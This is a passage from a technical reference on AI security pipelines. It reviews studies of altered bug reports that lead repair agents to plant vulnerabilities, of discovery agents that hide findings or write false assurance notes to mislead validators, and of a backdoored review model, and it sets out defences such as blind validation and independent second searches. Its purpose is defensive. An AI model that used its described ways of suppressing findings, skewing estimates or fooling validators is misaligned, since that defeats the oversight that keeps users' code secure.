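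Of the patches that fixed the original bug and passed the tests, 71–91% also contained the vulnerability, and the researchers could exploit 10–73% by running them with inputs meant to trigger it. They consider the 10–73% range a lower bound because they could not try every possible trigger.

The 71–91% range covers only successful repairs, and many repairs failed. The highest figure came from mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fixed only 11% of the bugs. Multiplying the two rates shows that about 10% of all its attempts produced a vulnerable patch that passed the tests. The same calculation gives 8–39% across all twelve combinations, so stronger repair agents could produce more of these patches even when a smaller share of their correct patches was vulnerable.

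Trad and colleagues followed in 2026 with SWEADV, a set of 750 altered reports covering 150 bugs and five kinds of planted flaw: command execution, unsafe loading of stored data, file access outside the permitted folder, denial of service and weak hashing. They tested mini-SWE-agent with three models. They counted an attack as successful only if the patch passed the project's tests and contained the intended flaw, connected to the repaired code. They checked the patches with fixed rules and also ran them with trigger inputs to confirm that the flaw could be activated.

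| Model | Bugs fixed, ordinary report | Bugs fixed, altered report | Planted flaw in patch | Passed the tests with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 55.3% | 63.5% | 81.7% | 52.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 76.0% | 72.9% | 75.2% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-R | 67.3% | 64.1% | 76.3% | 48.5% |

The last column is a share of all attempts, so the most comparable SWExploit figure is the calculated 8–39%. The altered reports barely reduced the number of bugs the agents fixed, so a team that watched only its repair rate would have missed the attack. The attack's success rate also varied with the type of flaw. With MiniMax-M2.5, it ranged from 44.7% for file access to 64.0% for weak hashing, which is easier to pass off as an ordinary helper function.

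Trad and colleagues also reran SWExploit on the same three models, where it succeeded in only 18.8–26.4% of attempts. SWExploit normally adapts its reports to the agent under attack, but the rerun used existing reports for one type of flaw and reconstructed those for the other four. The low success rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that newer models resist the original attack better. The SWEADV reports also had an advantage, because the researchers kept only those that had already led another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to introduce the flaw in a trial. The 48.5–54.0% range thus describes preselected attacks, and an attacker's first attempt would probably succeed less often.

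The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.5 the 206 reports that had fooled all three models. It produced a vulnerable patch that passed the tests in 85.4% of cases. These were the most effective attacks in the set, so that rate is a poor guide to the model's average behaviour. But even if no other report had worked on Opus, about 23% of all 750 would have.

Neither study reports how often an unaltered report leads to the same flaw. Both looked for specific planted code that a repair based on an unaltered report would almost never contain, so their success rates are probably close to the steering value defined earlier. For an actual vulnerability pipeline, these rates could be too high or too low. They could be too high because neither study put a validator between the report and the repair agent, and a validator might notice a strange request. A validator that only reproduced the bugs would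 have let the reports through, though, because the bugs were real. The rates could be too low because the attackers couldn't change the tests, whereas a compromised discovery agent may write the regression test itself.

### Detecting the patches afterwards

Chen and colleagues tried several defences that work on the report's text. A filter for unnatural wording performed worse than chance, and a detector of harmful content caught almost nothing, because the reports read like normal maintenance requests. Having a model rephrase the reports barely helped. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share of correct patches that contained the flaw fell only from 80% to 76%. Rephrasing keeps the request, so an agent that only summarises a finding is unlikely to remove a harmful recommendation.

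A model acting as a judge did better, with F1 scores of 0.61–0.68. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is a perfect score.

Trad and colleagues tested detectors on the finished patches, including two static checkers, Semgrep and Bandit. Of the vulnerable patches that had passed the tests, Semgrep flagged 31.6–39.6% and Bandit flagged 10.4–13.2%. Model judges given the patch and the checkers' warnings classified 55.4% of cases correctly on average. When they were also given the original report, the average rose to 65.9%, and the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.8%.

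The published scores fit a test set with about four vulnerable patches for every sound one, so a detector that flagged everything would have been right about 80% of the time. This makes it misleading to describe 55.4% as slightly better than a coin toss, as the researchers do. The share of attacks each detector caught is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy and F1 score imply that it caught roughly 70% of the vulnerable patches and raised few false alarms. It would be useful as one check among several, but it would miss almost one attack in three.

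The researchers sampled 600 of the judges' misses and had another model sort them by cause. In 359 cases, the judge had accepted the planted code as part of a normal bug fix or feature. In another 161, it had looked for an open statement of malicious intent and found none. Only 21 misses came from treating security or audit language as a harmless explanation, but the sampled cases mostly involved ordinary bug reports. In a vulnerability pipeline, almost every change comes with a security reason, so a judge would have more opportunities to make that mistake.

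## Missing findings and false reassurance

The attacks on repair agents all used a report that contained something harmful. Suppressing a finding or falsely reporting that code is safe leaves a real flaw unfixed and gives reviewers no patch to inspect.

### What the validator never receives

If the discovery agent finds the buffer flaw in the image-reading library but leaves it off its list, the validator receives the same list as it would if the flaw did not exist. Even a perfect validator would therefore give the same answer in both cases.

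A validator can observe an agent's *precision*, the share of its reported findings that are real, but not its *recall*, the share of real flaws that it reports. Suppose the code has 80 real flaws, and an honest agent reports 50 findings, 40 of them real. Its precision is 80% and its recall is 50%. A compromised agent that omits one of those 40 still has a precision of 79.6%. If it also drops three of its weakest false alarms, its precision rises to 84.8%, so it looks more reliable than the honest agent.

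A missing finding isn't suspicious by itself, because honest agents miss many flaws. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on 265 code changes, almost all of which had introduced a real vulnerability into a widely used project such as Firefox or OpenSSL. The agents could read the change and the repository but received no hint about the flaw. Recall ranged from 32.5% to 78.1%, and the best agent missed 58 of the 265.

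In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the cause, but a judging model classified it as a different fault. One change to curl, a data-transfer tool, left a request pointing into memory that the program later frees. All eight agents reported something in that file, but four described a memory leak and three called the line a logic bug. A compromised agent could deliberately misdescribe a flaw in the same way. The team would then fix a minor problem in the right place, and the records would show that an agent had examined that code.

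*Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) examines twelve open-source scanning tools and gives three explanations for a report with no findings: the code is clean, the model missed the flaw, or the tool dropped the flaw before or after the model's analysis. In one demonstration, six tools dropped the same vulnerable file before any model read its code, and five of them did not mention this in their reports. Evron recommends that tools list everything they skip, with a reason, and record "not analyzed" separately from "clean". This would make it harder for a compromised agent to pass off suppressed findings as a gap in coverage. The surrounding program has to write the list, because the agent could falsify its own. Even an accurate list shows only which files the agent opened, not whether it reported everything it found in them.

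### Notes that claim a check exists

False assurance affects code that somebody is already examining. Suppose a validator is about to audit the function with the buffer flaw, but the discovery agent has left the note "this access is checked". The validator then has a reason to skip the function. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) measured how often language models accept such notes.

The study used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a public dataset. Each pair contains a vulnerable function and its patched version. An analysis program produced notes on risky operations such as array accesses. Each note listed the conditions that held at that point or what the function failed to guarantee. A model then read the function and the notes and judged the function safe or vulnerable. Eleven model configurations from four vendors ran 16,572 of these audits.

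The study's six conditions differed only in the notes the model received. In four of them, it received no notes, all the true notes, only true notes about operations affected by the fix, or only true notes about other operations. In the other two, it received false assurances that a missing check existed or false alarms that a check added by the fix was missing. The model could disprove the false notes by reading the function. One assurance cited line 12 as the check on an index, but line 12 only returned an error code.

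Liu and Gao compared the false notes with true notes about the same operations in the same functions. The model had notes in both cases, so any consistent difference in the verdicts came from whether the notes were true. The table gives the results for the first four configurations.

| Configuration | Vulnerable functions detected: true notes → false assurances | Patched functions cleared: true notes → false alarms |
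|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 0.75 → 0.64 | 0.67 → 0.79 |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 0.87 → 0.90 | 0.37 → 0.55 |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 0.97 → 0.83 | 0.29 → 0.32 |
| qwen-plus | 0.88 → 0.87 | 0.31 → 0.39 |

False assurances lowered deepseek-chat's recall on 83 vulnerable functions from 0.75 to 0.64. Its chance of missing a flaw therefore rose by 0.11, which is the steering value. With them, it missed ten flaws that it caught with true notes, and caught one that it missed with true notes (p = 0.012, where p is the chance of a difference at least this large if the notes' truth had no effect).

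False alarms, by contrast, often raised accuracy. An alarm prompts the model to look for a missing check at a particular operation. In a patched function the check is there, so the model finds it and dismisses the alarm. An assurance gives the model no reason to look. Deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%.

When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check the notes one claim at a time, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. False assurances may be somewhat harder to refute, because the model has to establish that no check exists anywhere on the path to the operation. In 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, it refuted every false assurance for 36 of the vulnerable functions and every false alarm for 48 of the patched ones.

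### Measuring the direction of the effect

Accuracy can hide how much a model trusts its notes. Qwen-plus judged 77% of functions vulnerable even with true notes, so a false alarm could hardly push it further. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved the verdicts towards its own claim:

*Assurance shift = P(safe | false assurances) − P(safe | true notes)*

*Alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarms) − P(vulnerable | true notes)*

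*Asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift*

The assurance shift was calculated on vulnerable functions and the alarm shift on patched ones. An asymmetry of 0 means the model follows both kinds of false note equally, and a positive value means it follows false assurances more than false alarms.

They devised this measure after seeing results from the first four configurations, so they fixed the hypothesis and the analysis before testing it on seven new models. The average asymmetry was +0.16 (95% confidence interval +0.10 to +0.24). False assurances moved verdicts 0.11 towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 0.06 away from "vulnerable". Six of the seven models had a positive asymmetry, and four lost a statistically significant 13–19 points of recall under false assurances.

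The study is a preprint. The models saw each C or C++ function in isolation, whereas a validator in a real pipeline could also open the calling code. The prompt described the analysis as exact for the function's own code, which may have led the models to rely on the notes more than they would on a discovery agent's remark. The study tested models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, but none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The effect also varied between samples. On a later set of 300 pairs, deepseek-chat lost only 6 points, which was not significant, while qwen-plus, which had seemed unaffected before, lost 11.

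### Verdicts without a reason

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including some from those three companies. In one experiment they told the model that an automated analysis had marked the function "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE", without giving a reason. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 28 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions with the "VULNERABLE" label than with the "SAFE" label, but it also wrongly flagged 32 points more of the sound ones. GPT-5.2, by contrast, found fewer flaws when the label was "VULNERABLE".

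The researchers also varied the author's reputation and the wording of the task. Across all these cues, the false-positive rate changed almost exactly as much as recall did, with a slope of 0.994. The cues made the model more or less likely to call code vulnerable, but no better at distinguishing vulnerable code from safe code.

This seems to conflict with Liu and Gao's result, where false alarms often made the models more accurate. The results probably differ because Liu and Gao's alarms named an operation the model could look up, while a bare verdict gives it nothing to check. The two studies used different models and prompts, so this explanation needs a direct test. It still suggests that a pipeline should remove overall verdicts from a discovery agent's notes before validation and keep the specific claims for checking.

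Shahriar and colleagues also simulated a code-review pipeline in which an attacker forged the information accompanying a vulnerable code change. The forged material named a respected author, listed security checks that the code had supposedly passed and mentioned the cost of false alarms. It reversed 97% of the correct detections made by Llama 3.3, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for GPT-5.2 and 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The list of passed checks, which most resembles a discovery agent's false assurance, reversed 6–67% of correct detections by itself. A model would also lose some of these detections if it repeated the same review.

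Reassuring text doesn't always make a model miss a vulnerability. Thornton (2026), whose study Evron cites, found that code comments arguing that the code was safe had no significant overall effect on detection across eight models, though they caused 28 individual misses.

### Checking each assurance separately

The simplest defence is to warn the model, but warnings were unreliable in both studies. Shahriar and colleagues tried two warnings. With the stronger one, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 69% on Llama 3.3 but rose from 16% to 25% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Liu and Gao reworded assurances as claims that the model still had to verify. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points on the functions they used to choose the method, but on new functions the gain was about 8 points and not statistically significant.

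Printing the cited line of code beside each note had no effect on false assurances, even though the printed line contradicted the note. Removing every assurance didn't help either, and it lowered recall by 10 points when the notes were true.

Checking the claims in a separate call worked better. In the first call, the model receives the function and a list of claims, marks each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear, and quotes the line that decides it. In the second, it audits the function using the remaining notes and a separate list of the claims that the code contradicts. Liu and Gao finalized this method before testing it once on 300 unseen pairs. With deepseek-chat, detection rose from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances (p = 0.002), and it did not fall when the notes were true.

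For qwen-plus, the gain was only 6 points, from 78% to 84%, and was not significant (p = 0.13). Its recall with true notes fell by 5 points, which was not significant either. The evidence for the method is therefore good on one model and weak on another. The method also doubles the number of calls.

In the development tests, showing the refuted claims raised accuracy by 13 points, while silently deleting them raised it by only 6. A pipeline should therefore keep a refuted assurance on record and mark it as false. The record could also help expose a compromised agent. Honest agents give wrong assurances too, but several about the same component would justify a closer look.

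### A second, separate search

A separate check examines only what the discovery agent reports, so it can't reveal a flaw the agent left out. A second agent can search the same code without seeing the first agent's findings. Any real flaw that only the second agent reports goes to repair, whether the first agent hid it or missed it.

The overlap between the two searches also gives an estimate of how many flaws both missed. Biologists use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals. They catch and tag some, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) lists counting software faults among the method's other uses.

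Suppose the first agent finds 40 real flaws, the second finds 30, and 12 appear in both lists. The first agent found 12 of the second agent's 30 flaws, or 40%. If it found the same share of all the flaws in the code, its 40 findings are 40% of the total, which is therefore about 100. In general,

*Estimated total = (first agent's findings × second agent's findings) ÷ findings in common*

Together the agents found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain unseen. The estimate's standard error is about 19, so the true total could easily be 80 or 120.

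Both lists should contain only confirmed flaws, and someone has to decide which entries describe the same flaw. Matching by file or line isn't enough because, as the curl case shows, two reports about the same line may describe different flaws. Counting them as one would inflate the overlap and make the estimate too low. Anthropic has compared coordinated searches with separate ones. Only separate searches suit this method, because an agent that reads another's findings may repeat them.

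Shared blind spots have the same effect. The formula assumes that the two searches find flaws independently. In practice, some flaws are easy for both agents to find and others are hard for both. The easy ones increase the overlap between the two lists and the hard ones appear in neither, so the estimate is too low.

Yang and colleagues knew about 265 flaws in advance, so their results show how serious this can be. GPT-6 sol found 202 of the flaws, GPT-5.6 sol found 148, and both found 144. If the two models' successes had been unrelated, both would have found about 113. The calculations in the table are this reference's own.

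| | Invented example | GPT-6 sol and GPT-5.6 sol |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the first agent | 40 | 202 |
| Found by the second agent | 30 | 148 |
| Found by both | 12 | 144 |
| Found by at least one | 58 | 206 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 208 |
| Estimated unseen | 42 | 2 |
| Known to be unseen | – | 59 |

A team relying on this estimate would think it had almost finished, even though 59 known flaws had not been found. The two models are closely related and ran in the same program, so a less similar pair might do better. But using different models isn't always enough. In Evron's demonstration, four of the six tools dropped the file because of the same selection rule.

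More searches and better formulas can help. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that account for differences in how easy bugs are to find and how skilled searchers are. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a suitable estimate. If every searcher tends to miss the same bugs, even the better formulas have little data for estimating how many were missed.

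A compromised agent can also manipulate the estimate. If it hides flaws at random, the number it reports and the overlap shrink in proportion, so the estimate stays about the same. But if the first agent in the example can predict what the second will find, it can report the 12 flaws they share and only three others. The estimated total then falls to 15 × 30 ÷ 12, or about 38. Since the two lists now contain 33 different flaws, only four or five appear to be missing.

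### Planted test flaws

A team can measure an agent's recall by planting flaws in a copy of the code and counting how many the agent reports. The planted flaws have to resemble the real ones. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the agents found nearly three in four memory-safety flaws but only about half of the logic errors. They also did much worse when a flaw's cause was spread over several files. A test full of simple buffer overflows would therefore overstate an agent's recall.

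If the agent normally finds everything, a few planted flaws are enough to catch it hiding findings. Suppose there are ten planted flaws and the agent starts hiding a random 20% of what it finds. Each planted flaw has a 0.8 chance of appearing in the report, so the chance that all ten appear is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The chance that at least one is missing, which exposes the agent, is therefore about 0.89.

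Cloudflare reports that one agent run finds about half the bugs. If such an agent hides 20% of its findings, its detection rate falls from 50% to 40%. In a test with ten planted flaws, it would report four on average instead of five. An honest agent would report four or fewer about 38% of the time, so a result of four isn't enough to show that an agent is hiding findings.

Telling the two rates apart reliably takes about 153 planted flaws. With that number, a team can keep the chance of wrongly accusing an honest agent at 5% and still have an 80% chance of detecting the suppression. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. The usual formula is

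*n = [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²*

where *p₀* is the honest detection rate, 0.5, and *p₁* is the reduced rate, 0.4. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the 5% and 80% requirements.

This calculation assumes that the team already knows the honest rate. If the team must measure it in a separate trial of equal size, each trial needs about 305 flaws. The honest rate can also change without any compromise. In Yang and colleagues' study, moving GPT-5.6 sol from OpenAI's general coding tool to its security plugin lowered recall by 8.3 points, mostly because the model more often returned no finding. That drop is nearly as large as the 10-point drop in the example. A team therefore needs to measure the honest rate again after every change to the model, its instructions or its tools.

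### Suppression of a single flaw

Planted flaws reveal an agent that hides findings in general, but an attacker may want to hide only one, such as the buffer flaw in the image-reading library. The agent would then report every planted flaw it would normally find, and the test would miss the tampering however many flaws the team planted. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) demonstrates similar selective behaviour in a backdoored coding model, which passed vulnerable code in security review if the code carried a special marker and otherwise reviewed normally.

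One missing finding barely changes the capture-recapture estimate either. In the example with 40 and 30 findings, hiding a flaw that only the first agent found lowers the estimated total from 100 to about 98. Hiding one that both agents found raises it to about 106. Both changes are well below the standard error of 19.

If the second agent's search finds the hidden flaw, the team can fix it without knowing that the first agent suppressed it. Proving suppression would require evidence beyond the difference between the two agents' reports, such as a session record showing that the first agent identified the flaw before leaving it out of its report.

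A second search helps less if the attacker chooses a flaw that it is unlikely to find. If an honest first agent would find the flaw with probability *d*, and the second agent finds it independently with probability *r*, the steering value is *d*(1 − *r*), assuming the team fixes every flaw that either agent reports. In the earlier MDASH example, *d* was 0.96, so a second search with an even chance of finding the flaw would halve the steering value to 0.48. If the second search had only a one in ten chance, the value would still be about 0.86. Such flaws can remain even when a team uses many agents. All eight of Yang and colleagues' agents missed the same 23 of the 265 flaws. If the agents had missed flaws at the same individual rates but independently of one another, probably none would have escaped all eight.

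## Validation without the discovery agent's reasoning

A second search can find a flaw that the discovery agent left out. When the agent does report something, it usually supplies an argument with its claim, and the validator has to decide whether to believe the claim. Blind validation withholds the argument until the validator has reached its own verdict.

### How an explanation changes a verdict

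An explanation can change a verdict even if it adds no evidence. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models as judges of proposed answers. When a wrong answer came with a plausible explanation, judges rejected it 12.5–13.8 percentage points less often on average. They accepted 36–39% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when shown no explanation. They also accepted 10% of those answers when the explanation was empty, so some of the reversals would have happened anyway.

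Text written to persuade worked no better than a plain justification. A filter for persuasive language would therefore miss much of the problem, and an honest agent's mistaken explanation may mislead a validator as much as an attacker's. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that misleading reasoning can also make judges of web agents accept far more failed tasks as successes.

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on vulnerability detection. Six models were given 497 files from open-source projects, 247 with a known vulnerability and 250 with the patch applied. Each model examined every file under five framings, for a total of 14,910 queries. One prompt was neutral, two suggested that the file contained a vulnerability, and two suggested that it was secure. Each pair had a weak version and a strong one, and the strong one named the type of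 flaw supposedly present or absent. The table compares the neutral prompt with the strong reassurance.

| Model | Vulnerable files flagged: neutral → reassured | Patched files flagged: neutral → reassured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% → 3.6% | 96.8% → 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% → 79.4% | 92.8% → 66.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% → 53.8% | 95.2% → 49.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% → 8.5% | 68.4% → 5.2% |
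| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% → 75.5% | 95.7% → 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% → 88.8% | 88.0% → 71.2% |

Detection fell by 6.9 points for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not statistically significant, and by a statistically significant 21.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The weak reassurance changed detection by less than two points for each model.

The high detection rates under the neutral prompt overstate the models' accuracy, because the models also flagged most of the patched files. The researchers checked 240 of those flags by hand. About a quarter pointed to real bugs unrelated to the known vulnerability (57.5% for Opus 4.5), and the rest were false alarms.

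Many flags on the vulnerable files also gave the wrong reason. With the neutral prompt, only 54.0% of Opus 4.5's detections and 42.4% of Sonnet 4.5's identified the actual vulnerability. With the strong reassurance, the shares rose to 61.5% and 58.5%. By this reference's own rough estimate, which multiplies these shares by the detection rates, Opus 4.5 found the right flaw in about 52% of the vulnerable files with the neutral prompt and 55% with the reassurance, and Sonnet 4.5 in about 41% and 44%. For these two models, the reassurance seems mostly to have removed flags that gave the wrong reason. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, almost stopped flagging files and identified the actual flaw in only 8 of the 247.

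Deliberate attacks worked much better than these fixed prompts. By controlling the text around a code change, the researchers got 32 of 33 known vulnerabilities past two popular review tools.

They then removed that text and ran the reviews again. With the change's description removed, the tools caught 16 of the 32 cases. With the commit message and code comments also removed, the tools caught another 12. The tools had already missed the last four when given a bare, neutral description, three of them because of a bug in one tool. Removing the text therefore restored detection in every case the text had affected.

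This is close to blind validation, since the reviewer still saw the code but not the claims about it. The attack used false reassurance, though, so the result doesn't show that the same step would stop false alarms. Removing only some of those claims can also fail. Hiding only the description restored detection in 12 of 17 cases for Claude Code but only 4 of 15 for the other tool, CodeRabbit.

### Chain-of-Verification

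The idea of checking an answer independently predates vulnerability pipelines. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) used it to make a model correct its own factual mistakes. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the facts in the draft, answers them without looking at the draft, and uses those answers to revise the draft.

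The researchers varied what the model could see while it answered. In the "joint" version, the model could still see the draft. In the "factored" version, it answered each question in a separate prompt that contained neither the draft nor the other answers. Another version added a step that compared each answer with the draft and marked any inconsistency. The researchers scored the factual accuracy of biographies written by Llama 65B.

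| Method | What the model saw while answering | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | – | 55.9 |
| Joint | The draft and all the questions | 60.8 |
| Factored | One question | 63.7 |
| Factored, with a separate comparison | One question, then the draft for the comparison | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft added about 3 points, and comparing the answers with the draft afterwards added nearly 8 more. A validator that never sees the original case would miss the second gain, which is a reason to reveal the case eventually.

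The wording of the questions also mattered. On a task that asked for lists of items in a category, the factored version reached a precision of 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions that contained the claimed fact. In some examples, the model tended to agree with the fact in a yes/no question whether it was right or wrong. For the buffer flaw in the image-reading library, "What limits the width before this copy?" is therefore probably safer than "Does every caller check the width?"

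Chain-of-Verification used no source outside the model. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that the method may therefore confirm a wrong answer without any sign of trouble. A validator with access to the repository can check findings against the code, which is a better source than its own memory. But in Chain-of-Verification, the draft also determined which questions the model asked. A discovery agent likewise determines what a validator examines if the validator checks only the agent's findings.

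### The blind validation procedure

The earlier example of a crash blamed on a sound length check shows how the procedure works.

The pipeline first reduces the finding to a narrow claim and a location, such as "loading the attached file crashes the comment loader". An ordinary program should do this by copying fixed fields. An agent summarising the finding may repeat the discovery agent's argument in new words. In Chen and colleagues' tests, rephrased bug reports still contained their harmful requests. A free-text field for the claimed behaviour also needs a strict format, or the discovery agent can put its whole argument there.

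| Part of the finding | Does the validator receive it? | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Yes | The comment loader, in a stated version of the library |
| Claimed behaviour | Yes | The program crashes while loading the file |
| Inputs needed to reproduce it | Yes | The file with a 260-byte comment |
| Reasoning | Only after the verdict | The length check leaves the program in a broken state |
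| Confidence | Only after the verdict | Certain |
| Severity | Only after the verdict | Critical |
| Recommendation | Only after the verdict | Remove the check, and require the file to load |

Another reason the claim has to be narrow is that a verifier asked to solve the whole problem again can add a second chain of errors, as *Apodex 1.1* (2026) warns. The verifiers in the system of cooperating agents it describes therefore test one claim at a time, for instance by looking for a counterexample or checking a single number.

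The validator then starts in a fresh context, with no access to the discovery agent's conversation, notes or memory. This requires file permissions as well as a new session. Okta's agents, for example, could open earlier findings.

Next, the validator obtains the evidence again from the original source. It opens the code in a clean copy of the repository, because the discovery agent may have edited its own, and runs its own searches. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), verifiers judged an assistant's answers against the tool output the assistant had seen. When that output lacked important disclosures, most verdicts reversed once the verifiers received a fuller version. A validator that reuses the discovery agent's search results could make the same mistake. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a strict version of the rule to obtain evidence again, applied to agents that build checking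 software. An agent's evidence about its own work does not count, and a separate agent rebuilds the software and repeats every test from a clean state.

Before it sees the original case, the validator must record a verdict of confirmed, rejected or unsettled, along with its evidence and its own account of the cause. Nobody should be able to overwrite this record. In the example, the validator confirms the crash but traces it to the cleanup routine.

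The pipeline compares the two accounts only after that. Both describe the same crash but give different causes, so the recommendation to remove the length check is no longer supported.

During the comparison, the discovery agent's report must not count as evidence for its own claims. *ATOBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that attack systems to find weaknesses, applies this rule in its scoring. Its judges identify the claims in the final report, then check them against facts recorded outside it.

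### The influence of the location

Even a finding reduced to a location and a claim influences where the validator looks. While it reads the comment loader, it is not reading the code that handles the image's width, where the library's more serious flaw may be. A compromised agent can also pick code that looks dangerous to most models, or code where an attacker has planted misleading comments.

The location has even more influence when the validator is asked a broad question. In Alexopoulos and colleagues' experiment, Opus 4.5 flagged 95.7% of the vulnerable files and 88.0% of the patched ones with the neutral prompt. If half of a set of similar files had a known vulnerability, a flag would raise the chance that a given file was vulnerable from 50% to only about 52%. If an agent can direct such a validator to a sound file and have it asked "Is this vulnerable?", the validator will usually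 say yes. The validator should instead answer a question about one operation and cite the line of code that determines the answer.

A team can also mix control locations that no agent has reported in with the reported ones, without telling the validator which are which. If the validator confirms problems at a fifth of the controls, a confirmation by itself is weak evidence. This is this reference's own suggestion, and none of the studies here tested it.

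### How much a fresh session helps

Starting a new session is easy, but there is little evidence that this alone helps. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them under four conditions.

| What the reviewer saw | F1 score |
|---|---|
| The finished piece only, in a fresh session | 28.6% |
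| The full history of how the model produced the piece | 27.1% |
| The piece and the original request, in a fresh session | 23.8% |
| The full history and a first review | 21.7% |

Only the difference between the first and last rows was statistically significant. Song originally reported that the fresh session also beat a single review with the full history, but that advantage came from the first of three runs. The updated analysis excludes one run of the single review because Song could not verify its records. With that run included, the difference between the fresh session and the single review would have been significant.

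*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) points out another problem with the comparison. The fresh reviewer also could not see the original request, so two things changed at once. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) had cited the original result to support a vulnerability pipeline whose reviewers start without the first agent's reasoning, and that support is now much weaker.

Song's reviewers faced ordinary errors, and nobody had written the history to mislead them. Alexopoulos and colleagues' results suggest that a fresh session may help more when the withheld text comes from an attacker. But their reviewers no longer saw the misleading text, so a new session that still receives the discovery agent's explanation would probably not have the same effect.

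### Cloudflare's harness

Cloudflare published one of the fullest descriptions of a working pipeline in June 2026. It uses the term "harness" for the code that runs the models and controls what each one receives. The pipeline has one system for discovery and another for validation, and a database saves the results of each stage so that a crash doesn't erase them.

In the discovery system, three agents first map a repository and write a description of it. Each "Hunter" agent then looks for one class of attack, and can compile pieces of the program and try to crash them. A Hunter must state who the attacker is and which security boundary the flaw crosses before it can file a finding. Other agents look for gaps in coverage, merge duplicate findings and trace flaws into other repositories that use the same code.

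Validation starts inside this first system. Ordinary code checks that the cited files exist and that the proposed patch and test can be parsed. A single isolated agent then tries to disprove the finding. It cannot file new findings, because Cloudflare found that a Hunter allowed to judge its own work confirms everything. This restriction probably also keeps the validator from replacing a false claim with another bug in the same file instead of rejecting it.

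Findings that survive go to the second system, which uses a different model so the two can check each other. One agent removes duplicates. Another searches configuration files, internal documentation and tickets to decide whether an attacker could reach the flaw in production, and checks that the flaw still exists in the latest code. A "Fixer" then adapts the proposed patch and test to the repository. The test must fail before the change and pass after it. A person reviews every change before it is merged.

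In the first system, about 12,057 of 20,799 raw candidates (58%) passed validation. Findings from another harness brought the total in the second system to 13,841. The second system removed 5,442 as duplicates and set aside 1,154 that were low-risk or filed against the wrong repository, leaving 7,245 for engineering teams.

The 58% doesn't measure accuracy, because the candidates that dropped out include duplicates and findings that needed manual reproduction, as well as those the validator disproved. The validator's rejection rate fell from 40% to 11%, which Cloudflare attributes to better preparation for the Hunters. The rate would also fall if the validator had started accepting weaker evidence, and the published figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

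Cloudflare calls the validator isolated but doesn't say that the Hunter's reasoning is withheld from it. The validator's job is to disprove the Hunter's theory, so it presumably reads that theory. The Fixer also starts from the Hunter's patch and test, so a compromised Hunter could still attach a harmful patch to a real flaw. The human reviewer would then be the main safeguard.

Another stage uses the validator's rejections to rewrite the instructions for later hunts. This helps honest agents avoid repeating mistakes, but it could also show a compromised agent which claims the validator rejects. A team worried about steering could send back only a broad reason, such as "not reproduced", and keep the validator's detailed analysis for its own staff.

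### Two products that claim stricter separation

The documentation of two security products describes validators that work without the discovery agent's reasoning. In pwnkit's *Blind Verification*, the verifying agent gets the original input, the target's response and the path to which it should resend the input. If it can't reproduce the result, the scanner drops the finding. pwnkit's documentation claims that this removes 30–60% of raw findings, but gives no count of how many of the removed findings were real.

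The same page shows how easily extra information gets into the agent's instructions. It states that the agent receives only the exploit and the target, but also lists the attack category and the name of the attack template among those instructions. A label such as "prompt injection" is much weaker than an argument, but it still suggests what the agent should expect to see.

ProjectDiscovery describes a verification agent that has each finding retested without relying on the first agent's reasoning or approach. Each test ends in a verdict of confirmed, false positive or inconclusive. However, the agent that hands out the tests reads all the earlier output first. If it writes the instructions for each test in its own words, it could pass the original argument on to the testers. A program that passes on fixed fields instead would avoid this problem.

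### True findings that a blind validator rejects

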